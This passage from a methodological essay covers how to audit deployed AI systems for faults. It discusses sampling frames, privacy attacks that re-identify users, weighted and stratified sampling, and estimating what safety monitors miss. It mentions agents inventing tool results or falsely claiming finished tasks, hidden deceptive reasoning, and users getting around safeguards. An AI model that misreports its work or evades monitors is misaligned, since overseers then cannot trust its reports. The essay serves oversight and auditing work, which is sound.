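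How people use an AI system can change a lot in a few months. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks on Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Individual users barely changed their habits, and most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones.

The kinds of events a log records can also change. In the GitHub data, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions from 24 November to 8 December 2025 were requests for code review, which are rare at other times. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly counted these requests as agent sessions. An auditor who sampled sessions from that fortnight would have drawn mostly code review requests.

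The record also needs enough context for a grader to judge each output. A reply can look sensible on its own and still ignore an instruction from ten turns earlier. Some faults depend on the model's reasoning, such as stating as fact something the reasoning treats as false, and a grader who sees only the reply may be unable to detect them. For agents, the grader also needs the tool calls, their results and any standing instructions, which GitHub's session records often lack.

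### What OpenAI's simulation leaves out

Williams and colleagues list the ChatGPT traffic they excluded from their deployment simulation. They don't report what they missed by excluding it, so the right-hand column lists possibilities.

| Left out | What the omission could hide |
|---|---|
| Users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models | Faults in confidential work or on subjects people consider private |
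| Temporary Chats, which stay out of a user's history | Faults on subjects people don't want on record, such as illness, sex or lawbreaking |
| OpenAI employees | Faults in sensitive work inside the company |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Costly mistakes in business documents and decisions |
| The API, through which other companies build the model into their products | Faults that appear under those companies' instructions, and automated misuse |
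| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Harmful actions, such as deleting files or exceeding permissions |
| Conversations with file attachments | Misread documents, and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a file |

They also studied only "Thinking" models, which reason before they reply, so the results don't cover ChatGPT's other models.

Some omissions may make the sample more representative. Employees, for example, may spend much of their time trying to provoke faults, so leaving them out could bring the sample closer to public use. The exclusions also have different remedies. Williams and colleagues left out attachments because their software couldn't process them. OpenAI could fix that, but it would need permission to include people who have withheld their data.

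The researchers say their estimates best represent the traffic that remained after exclusions, but they don't say how much each exclusion removed. Readers would need those amounts to judge the possible error.

To cover agents, the team separately sampled about 120,000 records of employees using Codex. It could use only tasks for which it had a full copy of the code as it stood at the time. If tasks that touch outside systems were less likely to have such a copy, the sample would under-represent work in which an agent can do serious damage.

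### Protecting users' privacy

Companies can't simply publish a complete log, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. The usual precaution is to remove names and other identifying details, but AI agents with web search have made this much less effective. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took 24 interviews with scientists from a dataset that Anthropic had published without names, and linked 6 of them to specific scientific works.

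Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested such attacks on 822 invented interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The best models identified 47% to 48% of the people. The researchers then masked names and similar details in a sample of the interviews whose subjects had been identified, and for 85.3% of these, at least one model could still identify the person. Everyone in the study had chosen to share their identity and web pages on Reddit, so they were probably easier to find than most chatbot users. Replacing details with plausible false ones, a stronger edit, halved the models' average success, but it would also make it harder for auditors to judge whether a chatbot's reply to those details had been correct.

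A court can combine editing with limits on who sees the data. In its copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The National Law Review reports that the court instead ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, because a complete analysis also needed conversations that seemed irrelevant. The order was also statistically sound, because search results would have supplied cases of possible copying without the total needed to calculate a rate, and would have left out any case the search terms didn't catch.

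A second judge upheld the order. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the judge relied on the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order. The sample excluded business and API customers and, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, also lacked temporary and deleted chats.

Another approach is for the company to keep the conversations in-house and publish only totals. In the Bing Copilot study, software removed personal details, the data stayed on secure systems, and the researchers reported only figures that covered more than 200 users. One of them, Hicke of Cornell, did the work during an internship at Microsoft. Outsiders can examine the method, but they can't check the labels against the conversations.

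### Summaries in place of conversations

Anthropic has let outside researchers choose questions about users' conversations with Claude without sharing the conversations themselves. Its tool Anthropic Insights, introduced under another name in *Clio* (2024), has Claude answer questions about each conversation and then reports totals. For open-ended questions, it groups similar answers, has Claude describe each group, and drops groups with too few users. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

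The trial excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and its coding sample came only from consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic also edited or removed some results, mainly to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), these results covered between 3.0% and 4.3% of each team's conversations. Losing them matters little when studying how people use Claude, but it is a serious problem for an audit of safeguards because they include some of the failures the auditor wants to count.

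Mislabelled conversations are hard to catch when nobody can read them. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection that Williams and colleagues also used, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had caused this problem. It also warns that asking Claude to find a problem in every conversation will lead it to report one even where it behaved well. Anthropic therefore advises against using open-ended clusters to measure how often harms occur. A multiple-choice question with "no problem" among the answers is better suited to measuring a rate.

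Summaries don't guarantee privacy either. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the trial's results and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that this audit assumed too weak an attacker. Using a local copy of the tool and invented medical chats, they found that planted conversations could make a summary reveal private facts. Anthropic considers this impractical on its real traffic, partly because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know the details in advance. Their experiment doesn't show that anyone has extracted data from Anthropic's own system, but it is a good reason not to treat aggregation as proof of anonymity.

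### Donated conversations

Researchers can avoid depending on the company by asking users for their data. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. They collected about 138,000 conversations this way. The donors presumably had most of these conversations without expecting researchers to read them.

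The donors still don't represent ChatGPT's users. Karnam and colleagues recruited them through a website for paid research and required each to have at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The donors came from the United States and four European countries, and 61% were men. The sample is better suited to studying long-term use than to estimating a fault rate for the public.

Selection is a worse problem in publicly shared conversations than in donated histories, because users pick each conversation they share. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations with five chatbots from links that users had made public. Those users may well have favoured replies that were impressive, funny or outrageous, whereas a donated history also includes dull conversations.

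### How well WildChat stands in for private data

WildChat collected conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Users had to agree that their chats might be published. Because the dataset is public, outsiders can run a deployment simulation on it.

Williams and colleagues checked how well this works against OpenAI's private data. They regenerated the last reply in 100,000 random WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimated fault rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Like the forecasts from private data, these estimates are accurate enough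 to separate common faults from rare ones, but not to decide close comparisons between models.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because companies rarely show them a model's full reasoning. For deception and similar faults, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a similarly modest average effect from the same test on five models, but the error roughly tripled for one fault, concealing uncertainty.

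They also found that WildChat did much worse on six faults connected with tools and agents, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other faults. That figure must use a different average from their mean error of 3.6 for all eight faults of this kind, because an error factor can't be below 1, and six errors of at least 37 would bring the mean of eight to at least 28. A separate statistical measure also showed significantly worse predictions for the six, so the weakness is real, though its size is unclear. The comparison used ChatGPT traffic, which contains far less agent work than Codex, so it can't show how badly WildChat would do for a dedicated agent.

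This is partly because WildChat is old. The version in these tests dates from 2023 and 2024, before many people used agents, and about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. A larger version runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that much of its traffic after September 2024 was automated requests built from identical templates. Updating the data can therefore make it less like ordinary conversation.

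WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they resembled Bing Copilot's most active users. At the end of the period studied, writing text made up 55.3% of tasks in WildChat and 11.6% on Copilot. Anthropic found that WildChat leaned more towards casual and creative use than Claude's traffic did. These findings are compatible because Copilot and Claude attract different people. They mean that WildChat may misrepresent the use of other companies' models more than the use of OpenAI's.

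WildChat is particularly poor for measuring rates per user. It identifies people only by a scrambled version of their IP address, so one person can appear as several users, or several people as one. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that the full WildChat dataset has 4.8 million conversations and a version without toxic ones has 3.2 million. An auditor who measured harassment with the smaller version would miss many of the conversations most likely to contain it.

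### Public records of agent tasks

Newer datasets fill part of the gap for coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who installed a tool that logs their work with agents and attaches the logs to saved code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 of these sessions with 14,789 that developers exported with another tool.

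Developers who abandon a session may never save any code, so SWE-chat probably misses many failures. An AI grader gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. The share of abandoned sessions is unknown, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 65.9 if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a zero, and 51.2 if 30% had.

AgentLogs largely avoids this problem. GitHub displays the logs of its cloud agents on public projects, so Richards and colleagues could collect them without asking developers to opt in. The dataset has 635,886 sessions from May 2025 to September 2026, including those that ended in errors, with the prompts, tool calls and reasoning text. It covers only public projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), and GitHub's own Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs. The model's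 name is missing from a quarter of the sessions, which limits comparisons between models.

Larger records exist, but auditors can't grade outputs from them. Richards and colleagues describe a Microsoft study that covered 13.5 million coding conversations but published only totals. They also describe TraceLab, a smaller dataset whose creators removed the prompts and the agents' replies before releasing it.

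Sheahan and Carroll urge AI companies to test public agent data against private logs, as OpenAI did with WildChat. Without such a test, an auditor can use AgentLogs to estimate how often Copilot's agent fails on popular public projects, but has little basis for extending the estimate to private code. To audit agents that send emails or make payments, an auditor would need a different record, because all of these datasets come from programming.

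## Drawing the sample and weighting the results

An auditor with a good sampling frame still has to decide how likely each output is to be selected for review. Equal chances are simplest, but when faults are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their time on sound outputs. With unequal chances, an auditor can find many more faults and estimate their prevalence more precisely, as long as they know each output's chance of selection and correct for it.

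Suppose a system has produced 1,000,000 outputs. A software monitor has flagged 20,000 of them for human review, and 30% of those are faulty. Among the other 980,000 outputs, 0.2% are faulty. That makes 6,000 faults among the flagged outputs and 1,960 among the rest, so the true prevalence of faults is 0.796%. The auditor knows which outputs the monitor flagged but not the fault rates, and can review at most 2,000 outputs.

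### Simple random sampling

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, and the estimate is just the share of reviewed outputs that are faulty. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the truth through the luck of the draw. With prevalence p and n reviews, it is:

**standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)**

For 2,000 reviews in the example, this comes to 0.20 percentage points. The size of the population hardly matters, so 2,000 reviews are about as informative for a billion outputs as for a million.

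This design suits an auditor who doesn't know where the faults are, or who wants to measure many kinds of fault with one sample. When it fails, it is usually because it finds too few faults. The 2,000 outputs would contain 16 faults on average, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 1.2%. For rare faults, the relative standard error (the standard error as a fraction of the prevalence) is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of faults found. Sixteen faults therefore give a relative standard error of 25%. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 faults, which requires about 12,600 reviews here and about 143,000 for a fault with a prevalence of 0.07%.

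*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2019) describes how YouTube tried to measure how many of its videos broke its rules. Uniform samples gave unbiased estimates, but they usually contained too few violations for the estimates to be accurate. YouTube's analysts therefore gave some videos a higher chance of selection than others.

### Stratified sampling

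A stratified design divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The auditor then weights each group's fault rate by the group's share W of the population:

**estimate = sum over groups of (W × fault rate among the group's reviewed outputs)**

If the auditor reviews 1,000 flagged outputs and 1,000 others, the expected result is 300 faults in the first group and 2 in the second. Dividing 302 by 2,000 gives 15.1%, about 19 times the true prevalence. The weighted estimate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.2%, which is 0.796%. Its standard error is:

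**standard error = √(sum over groups of W² × p(1 − p) / n)**

Here p is each group's fault rate and n is its number of reviews. The equal split has a standard error of 0.14 points. A simple random sample would need about 3,900 reviews to get the same standard error.

About 96% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged group, because it is so large. Moving some reviews there from the flagged group therefore reduces the standard error. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the best division makes each group's number of reviews proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)). In the example, this puts 346 reviews in the flagged group and 1,654 in the other, with a standard error of 0.12 points. Flagged outputs make up 2% of the population but get 17% of the reviews, because it is much harder to guess whether a flagged output is faulty than an unflagged one.

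| Design, with 2,000 reviews | Flagged outputs reviewed | Other outputs reviewed | Faults found on average | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 40 | About 1,960 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 40 | 1,960 | 16 | 0.18 |
| Stratified, equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 302 | 0.14 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 346 | 1,654 | 107 | 0.12 |
| Stratified, nearly all flagged | 1,900 | 100 | 570 | 0.44 |

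The last row finds the most faults and gives by far the worst estimate of their prevalence.

Neyman's formula requires the fault rates the auditor is trying to measure, so people use guesses from a pilot or an earlier audit. These guesses can be rough. An auditor who put the unflagged rate at 0.02%, a tenth of the true figure, would split the reviews 796 to 1,204 and still get a standard error of 0.13 points. The serious mistake is leaving a large group with very few reviews.

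Another failure is harder to spot. In the equal split, the auditor expects to find only two faults among the unflagged outputs, each representing 980 outputs. About one time in seven, the auditor will find none. The estimate is then about 0.6%, with a standard error of only 0.03 points, because the usual formula treats a group with no observed faults as having no variation. The resulting confidence interval, roughly 0.54% to 0.66%, excludes the true value.

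Stratifying helps only if the groups differ in their fault rates. In Gan and colleagues' simulated audits of stereotyping, using a single prompt template gave an average error of 10.63 points relative to the full-set score. Drawing at random from all the combinations of conditions cut the error to 1.86 points. Stratifying by task, role and other conditions cut it only to 1.75, and ranked the models slightly less accurately. Nearly all the improvement came from covering the whole range of conditions, which a random sample already does.

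### Unequal probabilities

Many monitors give each output a risk score instead of a yes or no, and an auditor can use the scores to give each output its own inclusion probability π. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952, then counts each faulty output in the sample 1/π times. For a population of N outputs:

**estimated prevalence = (sum of 1/π over the faulty outputs found) / N**

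A faulty output that has probability π of entering the sample counts as 1/π faults when it is selected, so on average it adds exactly one fault to the estimated total. This holds for every faulty output, so poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The weights remove the bias that the covariance between selection and faults causes in an unweighted rate.

The equal split is a special case. Flagged outputs have a 1 in 20 chance of selection and the others 1 in 980, so the estimated total is 300 × 20 + 2 × 980, or 7,960 faults.

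Weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of selection. If the auditor reviews only flagged outputs, the weighted total is 6,000 faults and the estimated prevalence is 0.6%. That estimate would be the same whether the other 980,000 outputs were all sound or all faulty, because none of them can enter the sample. Giving the flagged outputs larger weights to represent the others would assume that both groups have the same fault rate, which would put the prevalence at 30%. The auditor can make a better assumption about the unflagged outputs, but can't test it with this sample.

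The remedy is to give every output in the frame a known chance of selection, which shouldn't be too small. If a faulty output with a 1 in 100,000 chance were selected, it would add 100,000 faults to the estimated total and 10 percentage points to the estimated prevalence.

Pinterest uses this kind of design every day to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, which ensures that every listed post can be selected. Posts without a score get a typical one. A language model then labels the selected posts. In three policy areas, using the risk scores raised the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8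 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone.

Dobi and colleagues also ran simulations to find out how strongly to favour risky posts. Using the unmodified scores made the margin of error 46% narrower than ignoring them. Squaring the scores, which favours risky posts more, narrowed it by about another 15%. Raising them to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as using the unmodified scores, because violating posts with low scores were then almost never selected, and any that were selected had an outsized effect on the estimate. When the researchers badly degraded the scores, the margin of error grew by 63% while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, as the theory predicts.

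Pinterest's dashboards also show an "effective sample size", which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. A low value shows that a few outputs carry too much weight, but the measure is a poor guide to precision because it reflects only how much the weights vary, not the benefit of reviewing more outputs where faults are common. For the equal split in the example, it is 1,041, although that design is as precise as a random sample of about 3,900. In the Pinterest simulation, squaring the scores cut the effective sample size to 8% of the actual sample size while the margin of error was still shrinking.

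The same idea applies to a single prompt, which may produce a harmful reply only once in a million tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes sampling replies from a second, less safe model and weighting each by the tested model's probability of producing it divided by the second model's. If the tested model gives a certain harmful reply one time in a million and the second model one time in a hundred, that reply counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The result estimates the chance of harm each time the prompt is sent, regardless of how often people send it. The method can't account for harmful replies that the second model never produces.

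### When reviewers find no faults

Even if a sample contains no faults, the prevalence may be above zero. If the prevalence is p, the chance of finding no faults in n random reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains, for drug trials, that this limit is close to 3/n for samples larger than 30. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

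The rule corrects the misleading margin of error in the equal split. If a sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs contains no faults, up to 0.3% of all unflagged outputs could still be faulty. That would add 0.29 percentage points to the 0.6% from the flagged group, giving an upper limit of about 0.89%, which is above the true value.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

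If auditors need to see a fault more than once to recognise it, they get a much weaker limit. Williams and colleagues audited 700,000 conversations, for which the rule of three would give a limit of about 1 in 233,000. Their limit was about 1 in 35,000 because they required ten sightings and allowed for up to ten new kinds of fault, any of which they might miss by chance.

### Several outputs from one user

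These formulas treat each review as independent evidence. But outputs from one user are often alike, because the user keeps asking about the same subject or has found a prompt that makes the system fail. After the first few, more outputs from the same user add little information.

Let ρ be the correlation between faults in two outputs from the same user. It is 0 if one output's quality provides no information about the other's, and 1 if a user's outputs are all faulty or all sound. If the auditor reviews k outputs from each user, the variance of the estimate is larger than for the same number of outputs from different users by a factor of:

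**1 + (k − 1) × ρ**

If auditors review 20 outputs from each of 100 users, and outputs from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimate is 2.9 times what it would be if every output came from a different user. The 2,000 reviews then give about as much precision as 690 reviews of different users' outputs, and the standard error for a prevalence of 0.796% rises from 0.20 to 0.34 percentage points.

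The loss is much larger in System A from the previous section, where 10 of the 1,000 users had 20 faults each in their 100 turns, which gives a correlation of about 0.19. An auditor who read every turn from 20 random users would have 2,000 reviews, but they would give only about as much information as 100 independently sampled turns. There is an 82% chance that none of those 20 users is among the 10 affected, so the auditor would probably find no faults. Applying the rule of three to 2,000 reviews would then put the prevalence below 0.15%, when it is 0.2%. The auditor could validly conclude only that up to about 14% of users might be affected.

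With a fixed number of reviews, it is usually better to sample many users and read a few outputs from each. To get a rate per output, the auditor then has to give more weight to heavy users' outputs. The auditor should also calculate the margin of error from the variation between users. Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users and then sampling what each one saw, to estimate the share of users who see at least one violation, but they leave that design for future work.

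### Active testing

Active testing uses a low-compute model to predict which outputs are most worth grading. People grade more of those, and weights correct for the outputs' unequal chances of being selected. The aim is to estimate the score the tested model would get if experts graded all its outputs, which are usually answers to a fixed set of questions.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, applied it to models from the Llama 2 and Gemma 3 families on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or contains hate speech. A guide model, often smaller than the tested one, predicts how large the tested model's error will be on each question. The auditor then draws questions one at a time, with a higher chance for those with larger predicted errors. A plain average of the results would make the model look worse than it is, so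 the m-th of M draws from a pool of N gets the weight:

**weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)**

Here q is the chance that this draw would pick this question from those still left. If all the remaining questions had equal chances, the weight would be 1. For a question with twice the average chance, the weight is close to 0.5 if the sample is small compared with the pool.

Across four datasets, four versions of the tested model and samples of up to 400 questions, active testing lowered squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. An auditor could therefore expect to grade roughly a third fewer outputs for the same accuracy, or to grade the same number and reduce the typical error by only about 18%.

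The method failed in one case because the human labels were wrong. It seeks out questions on which the model seems to make a large error, and a correct answer can look like a large error when the label is wrong. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 examples with the largest apparent errors in a set of film-review sentences and found that 75% had incorrect labels. Removing the examples with large apparent errors solved the problem. An auditor who plans to concentrate on surprising outputs should therefore have more than one person grade them.

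In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to four benchmarks where models write out longer answers, and it did no better than random sampling. They blame the weights, which become very large when the guide is confident about a question that the tested model finds difficult. The method is a rival to their own, so someone else might have adapted it better, but over-tilting caused the same problem in Pinterest's simulation.

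Their alternative is stratified sampling, with a small model choosing the groups:

1. The small model answers every question ten times.
2. The researchers put all the questions on which its answers agree into one group, and divide the rest into four groups according to how much the answers differ in meaning.
3. They allocate reviews with a version of Neyman's formula, using the average share of the ten answers that agree in place of the unknown success rate. Every group gets at least one review.
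4. They weight each group's result by its size.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however badly the small model predicts difficulty. The method needed 15.0% to 28.0% fewer graded answers than random sampling to reach the same accuracy, and 22.9% fewer on average. When GPT-5.4 nano guided the testing of GPT-5.4 on graduate-level science questions, 22 graded answers gave an estimate as accurate as 30 randomly sampled ones.

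The savings are modest partly because the design is cautious. The uncertainty term in Neyman's formula can't exceed 0.5, and the researchers add a constant of 0.75 to it. A question in the most uncertain group is therefore at most about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as one in the most certain group. This guards against extreme weights but limits the savings.

Both studies measured accuracy on questions with definite answers, where mistakes are far more common than rule-breaking in chatbot traffic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers remain difficult because the grading is uncertain. The guarantee covers only the pool of questions. To draw conclusions about real use, the auditor needs a pool that represents it, a non-zero chance of selection for every output in the pool, and correct human grades.

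### Prediction-powered inference

Active testing uses a model to decide what people should grade. Prediction-powered inference uses automated grades in the estimate itself and relies on people to measure how far off those grades are on average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse its use with language models as graders. The basic estimate is:

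**estimate = average automated grade − average of (automated grade − human grade)**

The first average covers the many outputs with automated grades, and the second covers a smaller random sample that people have graded too.

In the million-output example, the auditor can treat the monitor's flag as an automated grade of "faulty". The monitor flags 2% of all outputs. In a random sample of 2,000, people would on average find 0.796% faulty, so the auditor would on average subtract 1.204 points from the monitor's 2%. The resulting estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the automated grades are.

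But inaccurate grades can make the estimate less precise. Here its standard error is 0.28 points, while the auditor would get 0.20 by ignoring the monitor. The monitor flags 14,000 sound outputs and misses 1,960 faulty ones, and these errors add noise to the correction.

A later version of the method, PPI++, solves this by using a number λ to control how much the automated grades count:

**estimate = human average + λ × (automated average everywhere − automated average in the human-graded sample)**

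Setting λ to 0 ignores the automated grades, and setting it to 1 gives the original method when nearly all the outputs have only automated grades. The best value in the example is 0.298, which reduces the standard error to 0.18 points. Stratifying in proportion to size gives the same precision, because both methods use the same information, the share of all outputs that the monitor flagged. A better grader that caught 90% of faults and wrongly flagged 0.5% of sound outputs would reduce the standard error further, to 0.14 points.

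An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, rearranges the earlier formula for a judge's errors to give the true rate as (measured rate − *w*)/(*c* − *w*), where *c* is the share of faults the judge catches and *w* is the share of sound outputs it wrongly flags. Its standard error in the example would be 0.37 points, using Chen and colleagues' formula. The human-graded sample contains only about 16 faults, too few to measure *c* well. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than this correction when both use the same human grades.

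The gain depends on how well the automated grades match human ones. GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots' replies, according to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). If each chatbot won half its comparisons and GPT-5.2 erred equally in both directions, its grades could replace only about 13% of the human ones without loss of precision. The researchers responded by training a classifier to predict which comparisons GPT-5.2 would judge as people do.

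The correction depends on the auditor choosing the human-graded outputs at random. Suppose people grade only flagged outputs. The monitor called all of them faulty and people agree on 30%, so the correction is 70 points. Subtracting it from 2% gives an estimated prevalence of −68%. An auditor would notice that a negative rate is wrong, but a milder preference for suspicious outputs could produce a wrong estimate that looks believable.

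An auditor can give some outputs a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the auditor knows each output's chance and weights the human grades accordingly. Using earlier grades to choose each output makes the mathematics harder. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying the method to AI assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance, though recent extensions allow adaptive choices.

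### Finding faults and measuring them at the same time

Tax authorities have long had to use audits both to recover unpaid tax and to estimate how much goes unpaid. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some people because it suspects them of underpaying. It also audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, and it uses these audits, not the targeted ones, to estimate the national total. In 2019 it put that total at $441 billion. Critics complain that the random audits burden honest taxpayers.

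Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS on a method that uses one set of audits both to find underreporting and to estimate its national average. A model predicts how much each taxpayer has underreported. The method groups returns by predicted amount, picks a group with a probability that rises with that amount, and then picks a return from it at random. Because every return has a known chance of selection, the auditors can estimate the national average with Horvitz–Thompson weights. One setting controls how strongly the method favours returns with high predicted amounts.

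The researchers tested the method by replaying the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year, the method could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the results a year later. They repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data.

| How the method chose returns | How it estimated average underreporting | Underreported tax found | Average error (bias) | Spread of estimates | Audits that changed the tax by under $200 |
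|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Random sample | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | Model's predictions | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, some at random | Model's predictions | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Mostly highest, some at random | Random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| New method, strong preference for risk | Weighted sample | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
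| New method, milder preference | Weighted sample | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The new method found more than three times as much money as random audits, and about as much as the best alternatives, since the differences among the top five totals could be due to chance. Its weighted estimates were almost unbiased but less precise than those from random audits. With the milder setting, 600 audits measured underreporting about as well as 216 random ones would have.

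Model-based estimates have smaller typical errors when bias and spread are combined. The error is about 25% for the milder setting, 19% for always choosing the highest predicted amounts, and 10% for mixing in some random audits and relying on the model. For a single year's estimate, that last method would usually have been closer to the truth, despite its slight bias. Henderson and colleagues still reject it, because government guidance has called for statistically valid estimates and nobody can guarantee how large a model's bias will be. Averaging several years also tends to cancel random errors, but it doesn't remove a constant bias.

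These results all come from past audits, so taxpayers could not react to the new method. Underreporting is also very common. Even among random audits, 47% changed the tax by at least $200, whereas a random sample of chatbot replies may contain no faults. An AI auditor therefore depends more on a good monitor to find faults, and on enough reviews of unflagged outputs to measure what the monitor misses.

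An auditor can serve both aims without losing much precision. In the million-output example, moving from Neyman's allocation to the equal split raises the number of faults found from 107 to 302, while the standard error rises only from 0.12 to 0.14 points. An auditor who wants to give engineers more failures to study might well accept the larger error.

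## Reviewing flagged outputs and estimating what the monitor missed

In large deployments, software selects most of what human reviewers read. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes how reviewers on social networks get their work from automated enforcement systems and users' reports. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes using a language model to screen long queues first, so that people spend their time on likely violations. A monitor on an AI system also selects what people review, so it determines which faults they can see.

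### What flagged outputs reveal

In the million-output example, the monitor flags 20,000 outputs, and 30% of them are faulty. That 30% is the monitor's precision, and the other 14,000 flags are false alarms. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen flags is enough to estimate precision well.

Recall, the share of all faulty outputs that the monitor flags, also depends on how many it missed. Of the 20,000 flagged outputs, 6,000 are faulty. Recall could be anywhere from 0.6%, if every unflagged output is faulty, to 100%, if none is. Reading every flagged output would not narrow that range.

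A filter can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of what it should catch. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tested a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones (its recall). A filter that removed nothing would have been right about 94% of the time. The researchers were concerned that EU law requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation without defining the word, so a platform could publish the 95% and leave out the 33%. They recommend reporting precision and recall.

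### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually do a biopsy only when a screening test looks abnormal, so they seldom learn about the cancers the test missed. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain the standard correction, named after Begg and Greenes, with an invented example of 500 patients:

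| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of patients with abnormal scans and a tenth of those with normal ones. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each group to everyone in that group. This gives an estimated 67 cancers caught and 50 missed, so the scan's recall (doctors call it sensitivity) is 57%.

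For a monitor, the same correction is:

**estimated recall = F × p / (F × p + U × q)**

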